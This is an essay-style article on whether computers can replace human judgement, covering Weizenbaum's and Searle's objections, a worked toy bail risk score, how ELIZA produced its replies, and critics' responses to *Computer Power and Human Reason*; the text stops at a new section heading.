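# Whether computation can substitute for human judgement: Weizenbaum's and Searle's objections and automated decision systems

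## Three questions about computers and judgement

Courts, welfare offices, banks and hospitals use software to help make decisions such as whether a defendant goes home before trial, whether a claimant keeps a benefit, and which patient a doctor sees first. Before computers, officials and professionals made such decisions themselves, and they usually said they were using their judgement. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers have debated for decades whether computers can take over that work and whether anyone should let them. Two objections have shaped much of the debate. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in 1976 that people should not give certain decisions to computers, however capable they become. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding.

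### Weizenbaum and Searle

Weizenbaum (1923–2008) fled Nazi Germany with his Jewish parents at 13. He joined the General Electric team that built the first computer system for banking operations, and in 1963 he moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to the MIT News obituary *Joseph Weizenbaum, professor emeritus of computer science, 85* (2008). There he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation, and its users' reactions helped turn him into a critic of his own field. His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* became a bestseller, according to the historian of computing Martin Campbell-Kelly in his obituary of Weizenbaum for *The Independent*.

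Searle (1932–2025) taught philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1959. He first became known for his work on speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as promising or giving an order. In 1980 he published "Minds, Brains, and Programs", which introduced the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. The university revoked his emeritus title in 2019 after finding that he had violated its policies on sexual harassment. He died on 17 September 2025, according to *John Searle (1932-2025)*, a tribute by the broadcaster Robert Lawrence Kuhn (2025).

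### What the dispute is about

Suppose a court buys a program that recommends sentences, and a lawyer objects that a computer cannot judge. She may mean that the program will choose worse sentences than a judge would. She may mean that nothing inside the machine understands what a prison is or who the defendant is. Or she may believe that a court must not let a machine send a person to jail, even if it chooses as well as a judge and understands what it is doing. These objections raise three separate questions.

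The quality question is whether a computer can match the quality of human decisions. The answer depends on whose decisions serve as the standard, since a program might do better than a hurried magistrate and worse than a careful one. It also depends on what makes a decision good. Sometimes a decision can be judged partly by a later event, such as whether a released defendant returns for trial. But nothing that happens after a prison sentence is imposed shows that four years was right and three was wrong, so comparing sentences requires another measure, perhaps consistency between similar cases or the opinion of experienced judges.

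The understanding question is whether the computer understands what it decides about. When an official reads "lives alone with two children" on a benefit claim, the official's thought is about the claimant and her children. Philosophers call this property of mental states, being about something, intentionality. A program that processes the claim handles the same words as a string of characters. The question is whether anything in the computer is also about the claimant and her children, or whether the characters mean something only to the official.

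The permission question is whether people may let a computer make a decision, even if it performs well. Performance tests alone do not answer this question, because it concerns what people ought to do.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, as two examples without computers show. Before a football match, the referee tosses a coin to decide who kicks off. Everybody accepts this practice, even though the coin understands nothing and the opposite result would have been just as good. A retired judge who watches a trial from the public gallery may understand the case thoroughly and have a wiser sentence in mind than the presiding judge, but she has no authority to pass it.

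People who argue about computers often move from one question to another, each time relying on a premise that they may leave unstated. Some say that a computer will get a sentence wrong because it doesn't understand the defendant, which assumes that good sentencing depends on understanding. Others say that courts should use a computer because it predicts better than judges do, which assumes that good prediction is enough to entitle a person or a machine to decide.

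Weizenbaum was mainly concerned with whether computers should be allowed to make judgements. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), he complained that people had let technology determine their questions, so that they asked "will it work?" where a simple man would ask "is it good?". He thought people argue about what a computer can or cannot do "in principle" only once they have accepted the technical question as the legitimate one. His later book takes the same line. In a passage reproduced in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), he granted that computers can make judicial decisions, and may even reach correct ones in some cases, but held that the limits on their use are "ultimately statable only in terms of oughts".

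Weizenbaum did not keep strictly to the permission question. In the same passage, he refers to tasks that demand wisdom and says that nobody yet has a way to make computers wise, which is a claim about what computers lack.

Searle addressed the question of understanding. He argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind because of its program. He did not object to what he called weak AI, the claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. He also accepted that some machines can think, since he held that brains are machines that think, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. His argument does not depend on computers giving wrong answers, because the answers that leave his imagined room are correct. His conclusion concerns what running a program can and cannot produce, not which tasks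 people should hand over to computers.

Neither Weizenbaum nor Searle focused on the quality question. Weizenbaum conceded part of it, and Searle assumed an answer favourable to computers in his thought experiment. Psychologists, statisticians and economists have done most of the work on it by comparing human decisions with computed ones.

### Judgement and calculation

The subtitle of Weizenbaum's book is *From Judgment to Calculation*, a contrast that recurs throughout the debate. He took it partly from the political theorist Hannah Arendt. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, traces it to her description of policy-makers who prided themselves on being rational and "did not judge; they calculated".

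A single judge can do both. A legislature might fix a tariff for a driving offence: 30 days in jail, 15 more for each earlier conviction, and a third off the total for a guilty plea. If a defendant with two earlier convictions pleads guilty, the judge adds 30 days to the base of 30, then takes a third off the total of 60, which leaves a sentence of 40 days. Any other judge with the same file would arrive at 40, and if one arrived at 45, a clerk could point out the mistake.

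If the legislature repeals the tariff, the judge may choose anything from a fine to six months, and she must consider the harm, the defendant's circumstances and his prospects of reform. This defendant injured a cyclist while driving his mother to hospital. He is her only carer, and he has broken two earlier promises to stop driving. Each of these facts matters, but no agreed rule fixes how many days to add for a broken promise or subtract for a dependent mother. One conscientious judge might choose a fine and another two months, and no clerk could show that either had miscalculated. But the defendant, the cyclist and a court of appeal can ask the judge why she chose as she did, and expect an answer.

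In the first case the judge calculates, which means she reaches a result by following steps that someone has fully specified in advance or that training has fixed. In the second she exercises judgement, which means she weighs considerations that no agreed rule ranks and reaches a decision that others can ask her to justify. The need for justification excludes whim. A judge who picked the sentence by opening a book at a random page would also decide without a ranking rule, but she could not justify the sentence to the cyclist.

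People can calculate without a machine, as the judge does with her tariff. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computing, gave a purer example in 1948, a chess program written in ordinary language for a person to carry out by hand. He called it a paper machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the person following it need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols on the page are chess moves.

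The words "that training has fixed" cover programs whose steps nobody wrote individually. In machine learning, developers write a procedure that adjusts many numbers until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Those numbers then determine how the program turns new inputs into outputs. Weizenbaum's description was narrower. Berry quotes him as writing that a computer's decision would be "a logical process which could have only one outcome". Many current programs include a random draw, so the same input can lead to different outputs. They still calculate under the wider definition, because their designers have specified how the draw works.

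Under these definitions, calculation is a kind of process, while judgement depends partly on the kind of problem the decider faces and on whether she can answer for the result. The definitions therefore leave open whether a single process could be both calculation and judgement, and much of the disagreement between Weizenbaum and his critics is about that question.

### How an automated decision system works

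An automated decision system is software that an organisation uses to make, or help make, decisions about people. Four stages lie between the person and the decision: data, an output, a cut-off and an action. A made-up example, far simpler than a real product, shows how they connect.

A court wants to know which defendants are likely to miss their trial date. It starts with data, and someone has to choose which. Suppose the designers settle on two facts from the court's files: the number of court dates the defendant has missed before (m), and whether he faces another pending charge (c, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no). They collect several thousand old cases in which the court released the defendant and so found out whether he returned. A standard statistical procedure then looks for the weights that best fit those outcomes. Say it yields

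z = −2 + 0.7m + 0.5c

and that the program converts z into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A defendant with no missed dates and no other charge has z = −2, which gives p of about 0.12. A defendant with two missed dates and a pending charge has z = −0.1, and p comes to about 0.48. This is the output. It means that, if the old cases are a good guide, about 48 in every 100 released defendants with such a file would fail to appear. Which 48 it would be, the number leaves open.

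To decide what to do with a probability of 0.48, a court needs a cut-off, a value above which it treats a defendant differently. The second defendant stays in jail until trial if the cut-off is 0.4 and goes home if it is 0.5, even though the data, the weights and the man are the same.

Decision theory offers one way to choose the cut-off. Let A be the harm of jailing someone who would have come back, and B the harm of releasing someone who then stays away. Jailing a defendant has an expected harm of (1 − p) × A, and releasing him has an expected harm of p × B, so jailing does less expected harm when p is greater than A / (A + B). If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If a missed trial is twice as bad as a needless stay in jail, the cut-off falls to one third, and if the needless stay is three times as bad as the missed trial, it rises to 0.75. Once A and B have values, the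 rest is calculation, but the old court files do not contain those values. Somebody has to supply them or pick a cut-off directly, which implies a ratio between them.

The action comes last, and it is also a choice. A court that learns a defendant has a 0.48 chance of missing his trial could jail him or send him a text message the day before.

### Rules, scores and language models

The software in the middle of such a system can be of several kinds, the oldest of which is a set of hand-written rules. For example, an official or programmer writes a rule that a household with income and savings below set limits receives a benefit, and the computer applies the rule to each claim. When a result looks wrong, someone reading the program can in principle find the line that produced it, though this may be very hard in a large system. In 1972, Weizenbaum was already describing the programs that governments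 and armies relied on as "enormous patchworks of programming techniques".

A risk score is a number estimating how likely a person is to do or suffer something, such as missing a court date. The toy formula above produces one. The best known example is probably COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in parts of the United States have used to assess defendants. People choose the inputs and the event to predict, and a statistical procedure usually sets the weights. Some scores use so few inputs that the calculation fits on a card, while others combine hundreds in ways that no official could retrace by hand.

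A language model is a program trained on text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions. It computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could follow a given text. The software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. A clerk can paste in the papers of a case and ask for a draft judgment, and a benefits officer can paste in a doctor's letter and ask whether it supports the claim.

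A language model accepts almost anything that someone can put into words, whereas the designers of a risk score fix its inputs in advance. The model's output is prose, which can include reasons for the answer, rather than a bare number. There may be no numerical cut-off, but somebody still has to connect the text with an action, for instance by arranging for a claim to go to an investigator if the answer ends in "not supported".

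Organisations also combine different kinds of system. For example, a language model may extract a date of birth and an income figure from a scanned letter. A hand-written rule then checks them against the legal limits, and a score determines which claims an inspector looks at first.

### Decision support and full automation

The same program can play a larger or smaller part in a decision, depending on how its owner uses it. For example, two offices might use software that flags benefit claims as suspicious. The first office uses full automation, so a flag stops the payment overnight and the computer prints the letter to the claimant. The second uses the software for decision support, which means that a human formally makes the decision. The flag appears on an official's screen, and the payment continues unless she stops it.

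Many arrangements fall between these two offices. An agency may let the computer approve claims unaided but send every proposed refusal to an official. It may let officials depart from the recommendation only if they write down their reasons, which makes agreeing quicker. It may also divide the work by stage, so that the software computes the score and a committee sets the cut-off once a year. Anyone who asks the permission question about a real system therefore has to say which stage they mean.

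In the definition of decision support, "formally" refers to who signs the decision, regardless of how much that person contributes to it. An official who approves two hundred recommendations in a morning and one who reopens every file are both using decision support under this definition.

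## ELIZA and the illusion of understanding

An official who reads a recommendation on her screen has to decide how far to believe it. Weizenbaum (1966) raised that problem near the end of *ELIZA*, a mostly technical paper that explained his conversation program in enough detail for other programmers to copy it. He thought that a program loses its magic once people see how it works, and he wrote that few programs had ever needed explaining more.

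ELIZA ran on a large computer at MIT that several people could use at once. Each user typed sentences at a typewriter terminal, which printed the program's replies. Weizenbaum named the program after Eliza in *Pygmalion*, the flower girl who learns to speak like a lady, because its users could keep improving its speech. They did this by editing a script, a separate list of words and rules that the program loaded before a conversation. The best known script, DOCTOR, made the replies resemble those of a psychotherapist.

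### How ELIZA produced a reply

The program scans the user's sentence from left to right and looks up each word in the script's list of keywords. The longest list Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50, so most words in most sentences were not on it. During the scan, the program also replaces "I" and "me" with "you", and "my" with "your", so that a remark the user makes about herself can come back addressed to her.

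If a sentence contains several keywords, the program acts on the one with the highest rank. In Weizenbaum's example, "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. A reply based on "I" would be dull, such as "You say you know everybody laughed at you". He thought people who say "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind, so he ranked that word higher, and the program can answer "Who in particular are you thinking of". "Computer" and "machine" have the highest rank in the published script, so a user who mentions either may get the question "Do computers worry you" regardless of the rest of the sentence.

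Each keyword has a set of patterns, which Weizenbaum called decomposition rules because a match splits the sentence into numbered parts. In his notation, 0 stands for any number of words, including none. A reassembly rule then builds the reply from stock words and some of the numbered parts.

One line from the paper's sample conversation is "My mother takes care of me". The keyword is "my", with a rank of 2. The script also tags "mother" as a family word. After the pronoun swaps, the sentence reads "your mother takes care of you", and the program tries the first pattern listed under "my":

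`(0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0)`

This fits any sentence in which a family word follows "your", immediately or later on. It divides the sentence as follows:

| Part | Element of the pattern | Matching words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | YOUR | your |
| 3 | 0 | none |
| 4 | /FAMILY | mother |
| 5 | 0 | takes care of you |

The pattern has four reassembly rules, which the program uses in rotation:

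- `TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY`
- `WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY 5`
- `YOUR 4`
- `WHAT ELSE COMES TO MIND WHEN YOU THINK OF YOUR 4`

ELIZA has just used "Tell me more about your family" to answer a remark about getting along with the user's mother, so it moves to the next rule. It replaces the number in that rule with part 5 of the input and prints "Who else in your family takes care of you".

The rotation also explains some of the later replies. When the user answers "My father", the program prints "Your father", which reads like a therapist's patient echo. A little later she says that her father is afraid of everybody, and the program replies "What else comes to mind when you think of your father". The program was working down a list, although a reader may picture a therapist gradually focusing on the father.

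If the program finds no keyword, it can print a stock remark such as "Please go on" or, more impressively, return to something the user said earlier. For this purpose, it stores a reworded copy of any sentence in which "my" is the top keyword. At the end of the sample conversation, the user types "Bullies", which is not a keyword. The program then retrieves a remark from near the start and prints a question about whether this has anything to do with the fact that "your boyfriend made you come here".

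That last reply is the only one in the conversation that uses anything from before the user's latest sentence. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) wrote that any other continuity readers had noticed was an illusion. According to the L.A. Times' *The very first AI chatbot was released in 1966*, he evidently wrote the dialogue himself, so it probably shows the program at its best.

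### Why Weizenbaum chose a psychotherapist

Weizenbaum modelled DOCTOR on the method of the psychologist Carl Rogers, in which the client does most of the talking. If a patient tells a psychiatrist that she went for a long boat ride and he replies "Tell me about boats", she assumes that he has some purpose in asking, not that he knows nothing about boats. A clerk at a ferry office who gave the same reply would seem incompetent.

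The therapist's role therefore solved a technical problem, because the program could leave the subject to the patient and didn't need the information about boats that it would need to chat about them. Weizenbaum noted that the patient also supplies the therapist's side of the conversation, by assuming that the therapist has background knowledge, insight and an ability to reason. These assumptions may be wrong even when the therapist is human.

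The script did contain a little knowledge of the world. Its rule for "everybody" rests on a hypothesis about how people talk, as Weizenbaum acknowledged. But he had formed that hypothesis himself and written it down as a rule before the conversation began.

The illusion also depended on the user's cooperation. According to Weizenbaum, first-time users of DOCTOR were told to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and stay in that role. When people left the role, the replies quickly got worse. Weizenbaum said he had no plan to develop the program for therapy, although the psychoanalyst Kenneth Colby was already proposing to use conversational programs with real patients.

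### What Weizenbaum saw

In the best-known story about ELIZA, Weizenbaum's secretary asked to try the program and, after typing a few sentences, asked him to leave the room. She had watched him work on it for a long time and knew that it was a machine. Weizenbaum had already reported in 1966 that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. In later writings quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he recalled being startled at how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program, and wrote that even a short exposure to it "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

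This tendency became known as the ELIZA effect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described it in 1995 as people's susceptibility to "read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols".

Weizenbaum's observations are anecdotes, a word he himself used for the secretary's story. He did not report how many people had tried the program, how many had confided in it or what they believed about it. He also had no control group, such as people who received random replies. Because his instructions asked people to act as patients, they may have typed intimate things as part of the act. 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*, an article that accompanies a podcast episode, raises the similar possibility that people who talk to chatbots are often playing and have not been taken in.

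The secretary may have felt that the program understood her. She may also have wanted to stop her employer from reading her words as she typed them. People who write diaries also want privacy, and they don't think the diary understands them.

The stories also mix several reactions. Some users apparently mistook the program for a person. Others may have known that it was a machine and still credited it with understanding. A user could also confide in the program without believing that it was a person or that it understood. Separating these reactions would have required an experiment in which researchers asked users what they believed and varied what the program did.

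### The experiments Weizenbaum planned

Weizenbaum's 1966 paper suggests seating a person at a typewriter and letting her believe that someone in another room is typing the replies. The experimenter would then make ELIZA gradually worse to find out when she stopped believing this. In another version, the experimenter would tell her from the start that she was talking to a machine and ask what the conversation led her to believe about it.

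Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that ELIZA was built for research of this kind. On his account, Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people interpret what computers tell them, rather than a chatbot, and DOCTOR was the demonstration. Shrager points to the subtitle of Weizenbaum's ELIZA paper, which describes a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines. He also cites an outline from Weizenbaum's archive for a companion paper, about conversations in which people feel understood although the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they said.

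A 1962 article by Weizenbaum, about a program that played a board game, shows the same interest. In it, he joked that one could measure the success of an "artificially intelligent" program by multiplying the percentage of observers it fooled by the time they took to catch on.

Shrager presents his account as a hypothesis, and some evidence fits it less well. Decades later, Weizenbaum told the writer Daniel Crevier that he had taken all his tricks, "put them in a bundle, and started this ELIZA business", which sounds more like an engineer enjoying himself than a psychologist planning a study. Weizenbaum also never ran the experiments. The documents from the 1960s probably deserve more weight than an interview given so long afterwards, but they establish only that he wanted to study misunderstanding, not that he wrote the program for that reason.

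Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital used ELIZA to study conversation in 1967, because a program holds one side of the exchange constant. They complained that arguments over whether the computer was intelligent distracted people from this use. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel was also interested in how people made sense of such a program's replies, but never published the research.

By then a copy of ELIZA was displacing the original. Soon after the 1966 paper, the programmer Bernie Cosell wrote his own version in Lisp, and it spread among universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a magazine printed a short version that hobbyists could type into their home computers. Most people who say they have tried ELIZA have used a descendant of one of these copies, with a therapist's script. Weizenbaum's own code was missing until 2021, when Shrager and an MIT archivist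 found a printout among his papers.

In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe how they got the code running again in December 2024 on software that imitates the original computer. The printout differs slightly from the program in the 1966 paper. For example, it lacks the mechanism for falling back on a lower-ranked keyword when the first choice fails.

The recovered code is the basis of *Inventing ELIZA*, a book by Ciston, Berry and colleagues that MIT Press published in 2026. In an article about the book, Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) count at least five major versions of ELIZA and stress that DOCTOR was only one of several scripts. Others taught mathematics, discussed a poem about the Belsen concentration camp and parodied Richard Nixon. Teachers at MIT and Harvard used later versions with students.

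These findings correct the popular picture of ELIZA as a single trick that fooled everyone who tried it, but Janet Murray's introduction to the book repeats part of that picture. The L.A. Times quotes her as writing that people who talked to the program "thought it was a person", which was not true of the secretary.

### From understanding to credibility

In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum observed that people increasingly made important decisions in response to computer output. Whoever was responsible for such a decision had to judge whether the output was credible, and was in much the same position as a person talking to ELIZA. He saw "a certain danger" in how easily one could create "the illusion of understanding, hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility", as the program had shown.

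Weizenbaum's "hence" depends on a further assumption. Even if ELIZA's users credited the program with understanding, to trust it with a decision they would also have to assume that whoever understands their situation will judge it well. People often reason like this about one another, and a patient may take advice more readily from a doctor who seems to have listened. But Weizenbaum was right to write "perhaps", because DOCTOR gave no advice and reached no verdicts, so nobody he observed was accepting a judgement from it.

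The comparison with ELIZA also fits some kinds of output better than others. A table of figures does not imitate a listener. An official who trusts it too much is more likely to do so out of respect for numbers, or for lack of time to check them, than because the computer seems to understand. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence, whatever the cause. A language model can present its recommendation in prose that reads like a colleague's memo, and an official who reads it is closer to the position of ELIZA's users.

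The passage warns against believing a computer without good grounds. It leaves open whether a computer should be permitted to make the decision, because even solid evidence that a program's recommendations were reliable would not settle that.

Weizenbaum's first remedy was to build programs that exposed their failures. ELIZA kept a conversation going by hiding what it had not understood. He thought the real test of understanding was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what it was told. By 1967 he had a new version that could do some geometry. When a user asked for the area of a ball, it suggested treating the ball as a circle and, when the user refused, as a sphere. If a sentence fell outside its rules, it printed a message saying it had not understood.

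In that year's paper, Weizenbaum was even willing to say that programs like this one understood what people told them. He reasoned that nobody ever understands anyone else completely, because no two people share all their experiences. People say they understand each other when they do so well enough for the purpose at hand, and he applied the same standard to machines. In his view, people who claimed that a machine would never understand certain ideas could mean, at most, that those ideas were tied to objectives they considered inappropriate for machines. In his 1976 book, he argued that such objectives exist.

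## Weizenbaum's argument that some decisions should not be given to computers

*Computer Power and Human Reason* gives two arguments for keeping certain decisions away from computers. The first is that a computer cannot acquire the understanding that a judge or a psychiatrist needs, because it has not lived a human life. The second is that people who treat human problems as calculations end up with a poorer idea of what a human being is. The arguments are independent. For example, a computer that understood people perfectly might still encourage them to think of themselves as machines.

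### The argument from alien intelligence

The book's first reviewers disagreed about what it claimed. John McCarthy, who ran Stanford University's artificial intelligence laboratory, complained in a draft review that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them. McCarthy (1976) still listed what he took to be the main points, including the claim that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans.

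In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied having said this. On page 210 of the book, he had written that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could attain, at least in principle. On page 198, he had warned against arguing that computers can't do something merely because nobody yet knows how to make them do it. His actual claim, on page 213, was that a computer's "socialization", the knowledge it gains from its experience with the world, must differ from a human being's, so its intelligence must always be alien to ours in a certain range of human affairs.

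Weizenbaum did not number his premises. Combined with the passage about wisdom on page 227, which *Judging Computation* reproduces, they make an argument with seven steps:

1. Nobody can set an upper limit on how intelligent a computer might become.
2. What an intelligence can understand depends on the experience that formed it.
3. A computer's experience of the world must differ from a human being's.
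4. Therefore some human affairs will always be alien to a computer, however intelligent it becomes.
5. Some decisions, such as those of judges and psychiatrists, concern these affairs and demand wisdom, which comes from human experience.
6. People ought not to give a task that demands wisdom to something that lacks it.
7. Therefore people ought not to give these decisions to computers.

In the first premise, Weizenbaum concedes that computers may become much more intelligent. His conclusion does not depend on this concession, but it means that his argument cannot be answered by saying that computers will improve. In his view, even a much more intelligent computer would not have had a human upbringing.

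The link between wisdom and human experience in step 5 is an interpretation. On page 227 Weizenbaum says only that nobody "now" has a way of making computers wise, so nobody ought "now" to give them tasks that demand wisdom. Taken alone, that sentence supports a ban that would lapse if somebody built a wise machine. The ban would be permanent only if wisdom requires a kind of experience that no computer can have.

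Summaries of the book often credit Weizenbaum with a distinction between deciding and choosing. In the version given by Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a program can decide, but only a being with judgement can choose. That wording may come from his readers. In the passages that Berry quotes, Weizenbaum contrasts judgement with calculation, but he cared more about the grounds of a decision than about the word for it, and his use of "judgment" is inconsistent. On page 44 he writes that it is not the proper word for what a computer reaches by logic alone, while on page 227 he says that computers can make psychiatric judgments.

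### Whether a different life makes an alien mind

McCarthy (1976) answered within days in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, rejecting the idea that a difference in experience prevents computers from understanding humans. As a counterexample, he wrote that people who cannot see, hear or speak overcome these handicaps and develop world-views surprisingly similar to everyone else's.

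McCarthy's example shows that a mind can miss a great deal of ordinary experience without becoming alien. But a deaf and blind child still gets hungry, falls over, wants her mother and fears being left alone. She probably shares far more experience with other children than she lacks, and a computer has had none of it. So McCarthy refuted the claim that any large difference in experience makes a mind alien, but not the claim that the difference between a computer and a person does. To defend that second claim, Weizenbaum would have needed to say which experiences matter for which decisions.

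Weizenbaum hinted at why some decisions should not be given to computers at Davos in 2008, two months before he died. He said of an artificial companion that "she was never a child" and that "she has no history", according to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* Having been a child would help with some decisions. For example, it would help a family court judge decide which parent a six-year-old should live with, because she was once that age.

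On the other hand, judges often decide about lives quite unlike their own, as when they sentence people for stealing food without ever having been poor themselves. Weizenbaum's standard in 1967 was understanding well enough for the purpose at hand. By that standard, alienness is a matter of degree, and different kinds of decision require different amounts of shared experience.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate at Stanford, was critical of most of the book. His *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* described Weizenbaum's case against machine creativity as mainly "repetitious assertions of his personal faith". Lederberg did find one "persuasive kernel", that compassion and judgement need the lifelong experience of having been human or, as he put it, "of having shared love".

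Lederberg defended this idea on different grounds. Weizenbaum held that a computer's upbringing must differ from ours, while Lederberg thought it "unlikely and undesirable" that people would offer machines a human life. Lederberg's version is easier to defend because it requires only a reasonable guess about which machines people will build, not a proof about every machine they could build. McCarthy's objection does not refute the premise that experience shapes understanding, but Weizenbaum's "always" has little support.

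### What judges know but cannot say

McCarthy once asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, and thought the answer was nothing. Weizenbaum wrote in his book that even asking this was an obscenity. McCarthy wanted a definition of obscenity, and asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of avoiding it.

McCarthy's question reflected his research. He hoped to give computers common sense by writing knowledge down as statements in formal logic, from which a program could draw conclusions. If someone could write down everything a judge knows as such statements, they could give all of it to a computer.

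In his review *Wisdom and Machines*, the political theorist Ian Angus (1979) gives one reason for doubt. He recalls the teacher who tells a child that she cannot add apples and oranges. She can add them if she counts them as pieces of fruit, but she cannot use arithmetic to decide whether to count them that way. A judge meets the same difficulty when a tariff adds 15 days for each earlier conviction. The judge must decide whether to count a conviction from another country, or one from when the defendant was 14. The legislature can write a further rule, but then somebody has to decide which cases that rule fits.

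People with good judgement often can't explain how they reach their decisions, because they rely partly on tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words. In his 1972 article, Weizenbaum gave the example of a cyclist. A physicist can write differential equations that anyone riding a bicycle must satisfy, but nobody has to know the equations to ride. A new judge also learns partly by practice, through years of sitting in court and watching other judges, since other people can't put into words for her any knowledge that they couldn't put into words for a computer.

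In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based a general attack on artificial intelligence on this sort of knowledge. He argued that people can behave in an orderly and skilful way without following rules, even unconscious ones, and that explicit facts make sense to us only against a background of common sense that nobody has written down. If so, researchers were wrong to assume that they could turn all knowledge into formal statements.

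Seymour Papert, a colleague of Weizenbaum's at MIT, had already attacked Dreyfus's earlier papers in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He found "nothing but muddle" in Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess. Dreyfus did prove wrong about computer chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through vastly more positions than any person could. It matched an expert's results without copying the expert's skill. Dreyfus may still have been right about how people play, but he could not infer from that what a computer would fail to do.

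Weizenbaum's objection is a moral one, unlike Dreyfus's, which is about what computers can do. If a program sentenced offenders as well as the best judges, that would be evidence against Dreyfus, but Weizenbaum could accept that it did so and still say that no court should use it.

Learning from examples avoids Dreyfus's objection in another way, because a program may be able to learn from judges' decisions what the judges cannot state as rules. A developer can train a sentencing program on several thousand old case files and the sentences that judges passed, instead of asking judges for their rules. Suppose that experienced judges tend to be lenient with a defendant who is his mother's only carer. If the files record that a defendant is a carer, the program can come to reflect this leniency, even though no judge has ever said how much it should shorten a sentence.

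But the program can learn only from what is in the files. One judge may have been lenient because the defendant broke down when the injured cyclist entered the room. If the clerk did not record that, the program will treat the light sentence as random variation or link it to some other fact. The files also don't record which of the old sentences were wise, so the program may pick up the judges' prejudices along with their skill.

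Cases unlike any in the files pose a further difficulty, because the program has to treat a new case as similar to some old cases and different from others. Dreyfus discussed this in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), a later edition of his book. He accepted that neural networks can learn from examples without anyone stating the rules, but argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and had a body like ours. His claim is close to Weizenbaum's premise about experience, but Dreyfus was predicting how machines would behave, so developers can test it by giving people and programs the same unfamiliar cases.

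### Wisdom and competence

Even if computers lack something that good judges have, Weizenbaum's conclusion that courts must not use them also depends on his premise that nobody should give a task that demands wisdom to something without wisdom.

Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, agreed with Weizenbaum that there would be "an enormous cultural gulf" between humans and an intelligent computer. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"*, Kuipers (1976) also accepted that a judge or a psychiatrist needs a good deal of common culture with the people who come to them. A computer would therefore be unsuitable for either job, but he called this a technical judgement rather than a moral one. A court might similarly turn down a judge who doesn't speak the local language, without thinking it immoral for her to judge.

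The philosopher James Moor argued in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that a computer's competence to make a particular kind of decision is an empirical matter. On this view, a court should find out how well a program performs before concluding that the program cannot do the work.

An empirical test also needs a human standard. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976) warned that without such a standard, people could push Weizenbaum's view until even the worst human decision makers seemed better qualified than the best programs ever would be. Lederberg wanted the people we trust with ethical leadership to justify that trust on the same grounds that exclude machines, which some judges would presumably fail to do.

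Weizenbaum did not explain wisdom well enough for anyone to test for it, so it is hard to say who would pass. Angus made a similar complaint about judgement, arguing that the book concentrated on the defects of calculation and said very little about the alternative.

Weizenbaum held that even when a computer got a decision right, it would necessarily do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (p. 227). A long record of correct decisions, however well it tested, would therefore not have satisfied him. In the same passage he remarked that computers can flip coins in more sophisticated ways than the most patient human being.

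The coin comparison does not fit a program that does better than chance. But a defendant might reasonably object to a correct sentence if the program had reached it because of his postcode. This objection concerns the reasons for the decision, and it would apply equally to an otherwise wise judge who relied on the postcode. It therefore needs a separate premise, that a decision about a person must be correct and also rest on acceptable grounds.

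Buchanan and Lederberg proposed different ways to decide whether to trust a program. Both had worked on DENDRAL, a program that helped chemists determine the structure of molecules. Weizenbaum had mentioned it with approval in 1972 because people could check its knowledge against explicit chemical theories. Buchanan wanted more such checking, and thought a program became less dangerous if it could show its reasoning and users could question its assumptions. In his view, a competent manager would understand the basis of the program's decisions and be willing to override them.

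Lederberg expected some problems to need programs that grew more complex than anything their authors had written out in detail. He advised people not to trust such a program just because they trusted its designers, and to treat it as an experiment "to be validated only by experience". A machine-learning program that gives good results by steps nobody can follow might pass Lederberg's test but would fail Buchanan's.

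A modest version of the wisdom premise survives these criticisms. It is sensible not to give a task to something that lacks an ability the task requires. But this applies to any ability, and to human workers too, and someone has to find out whether the ability is missing. Weizenbaum's stronger claim depends on the premise about acceptable grounds.

### Instrumental reason

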